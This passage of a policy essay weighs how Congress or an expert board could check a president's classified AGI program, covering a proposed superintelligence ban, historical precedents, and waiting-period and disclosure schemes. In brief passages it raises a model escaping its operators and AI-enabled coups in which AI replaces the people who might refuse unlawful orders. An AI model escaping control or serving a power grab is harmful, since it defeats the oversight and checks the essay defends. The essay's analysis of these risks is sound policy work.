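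In 2014 the Obama administration freed five Guantánamo prisoners in exchange for a captured soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. It said the soldier's life was in danger. The Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Department had broken the law, but the finding had little effect.

Rivalries within Congress may be a bigger obstacle than the president. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December 2026 Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over him. Schumer had not said whether he supported one. In the House, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

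### A ban that only Congress can lift

Under a ban, the president would have to win votes in both houses of Congress before starting a classified AGI program. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describe a bill that would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal department, advised by a board of experts, had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and sets prison terms of up to 20 years for some offenders. Both versions were still in committee in November 2026.

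The pause in that bill would be weaker against a president than the ban. The new department's head, a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss, would decide when the rules were ready and adjust the computing threshold every year. To bind a classified AGI program, a statute would also have to name the government explicitly, because courts presume that the word "person" does not include it.

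From 1993 to 2003, Congress barred the nuclear laboratories from research that could lead to production of a new weapon of less than five kilotons. When the George W. Bush administration wanted to explore such weapons, it asked Congress to repeal the ban. Congress agreed but kept the right to approve any later engineering work. Nobody was claiming an emergency, though. In the 1980s, after Congress had cut off money for rebels in Nicaragua, Reagan's staff secretly funded them with proceeds from arms sales to Iran. An AGI program would be harder to fund that way, because its computing would cost many billions of dollars.

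If a rival really were ahead, a ban could delay the country by weeks while legislators debated, perhaps in public, intelligence they had only just seen. Congress can move fast when it believes in a threat. It authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a statute could guarantee a vote within ten days of a president's request. The 2001 vote also shows a risk, because presidents went on using that short text for two decades in countries Congress had not discussed.

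### The case for letting the president decide

The strongest reason for giving the president the last word is that some delays cause irreversible harm. If a delay let a hostile government gain a decisive military lead from AGI, voters could not correct the mistake at the next election. The president also knows more about the rival than experts on AI safety do. Hastings-Woodhouse partly accepts this. She would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she concedes that the two overlap because fear of losing a race affects how much risk people will accept.

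The argument assumes that the rival is ahead, and presidents and their advisers have misjudged rivals' progress before. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that the Germans had barely started, but the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of this finding. A board with access to the intelligence could at least have asked why the work was still urgent.

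The security argument also assumes that winning the race makes the country safer, which is true only if the government can control what it builds. A model that escaped its operators would be dangerous whichever country had trained it, and the board knows more about that risk than the president does. A foreign threat may justify accepting more risk, but it does not improve a bad safety case.

AGI also poses a danger that the hydrogen bomb did not. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that officials with exclusive access to superhuman AI could use it to seize power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that, as AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse or slow down an unlawful order. Past presidents needed thousands of people to carry out a secret program, and any of them could object.

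Perhaps the best answer to the emergency argument is that a president can act without advance legal permission. In 1861 Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court, defended the decision openly to Congress, and later received its approval. A president who is sure of his evidence can likewise break the rule and explain himself. Because this depends on Congress finding out, even people who reject a veto have reason to support compulsory disclosure.

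### Delay and disclosure without a veto

A more modest statute would let the president proceed over the board's objection if he signed a written finding, as the 1946 Act required presidents to do each year for bomb production. The finding and the board's dissent would go to a congressional committee at once, and the run would begin only after a fixed wait. This would work even if the president could fire board members, provided the dissent reached Congress before he fired them.

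On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. Critics told Common Dreams that his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. In a government program, though, a 60-day wait would give scientists time to repeat a worrying test, diplomats time to approach the rival, and members of Congress time to vote or to sue while a ruling could still matter.

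A waiting period is riskiest in the situation the president describes, because a rival who really is months ahead might finish during it. A president who believed that would ask for a waiver, and Congress usually grants one. Major arms sales, for instance, normally require advance notice to Congress, but in 2019 Trump's secretary of state declared an emergency over Iran and approved about $8 billion of sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries without the wait. A law for AGI could waive the waiting period in an emergency and still require the finding and the dissent to go to Congress the same day.

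A president willing to defy a veto might also withhold the notice, just as the administration missed its deadline for publishing the surveillance court's ruling on Section 702. But concealing a document from Congress requires the cooperation of the people who hold it. Some of them may refuse, and they could cite a clear law. A board member could also describe the vote to the committee in person in its secure room.
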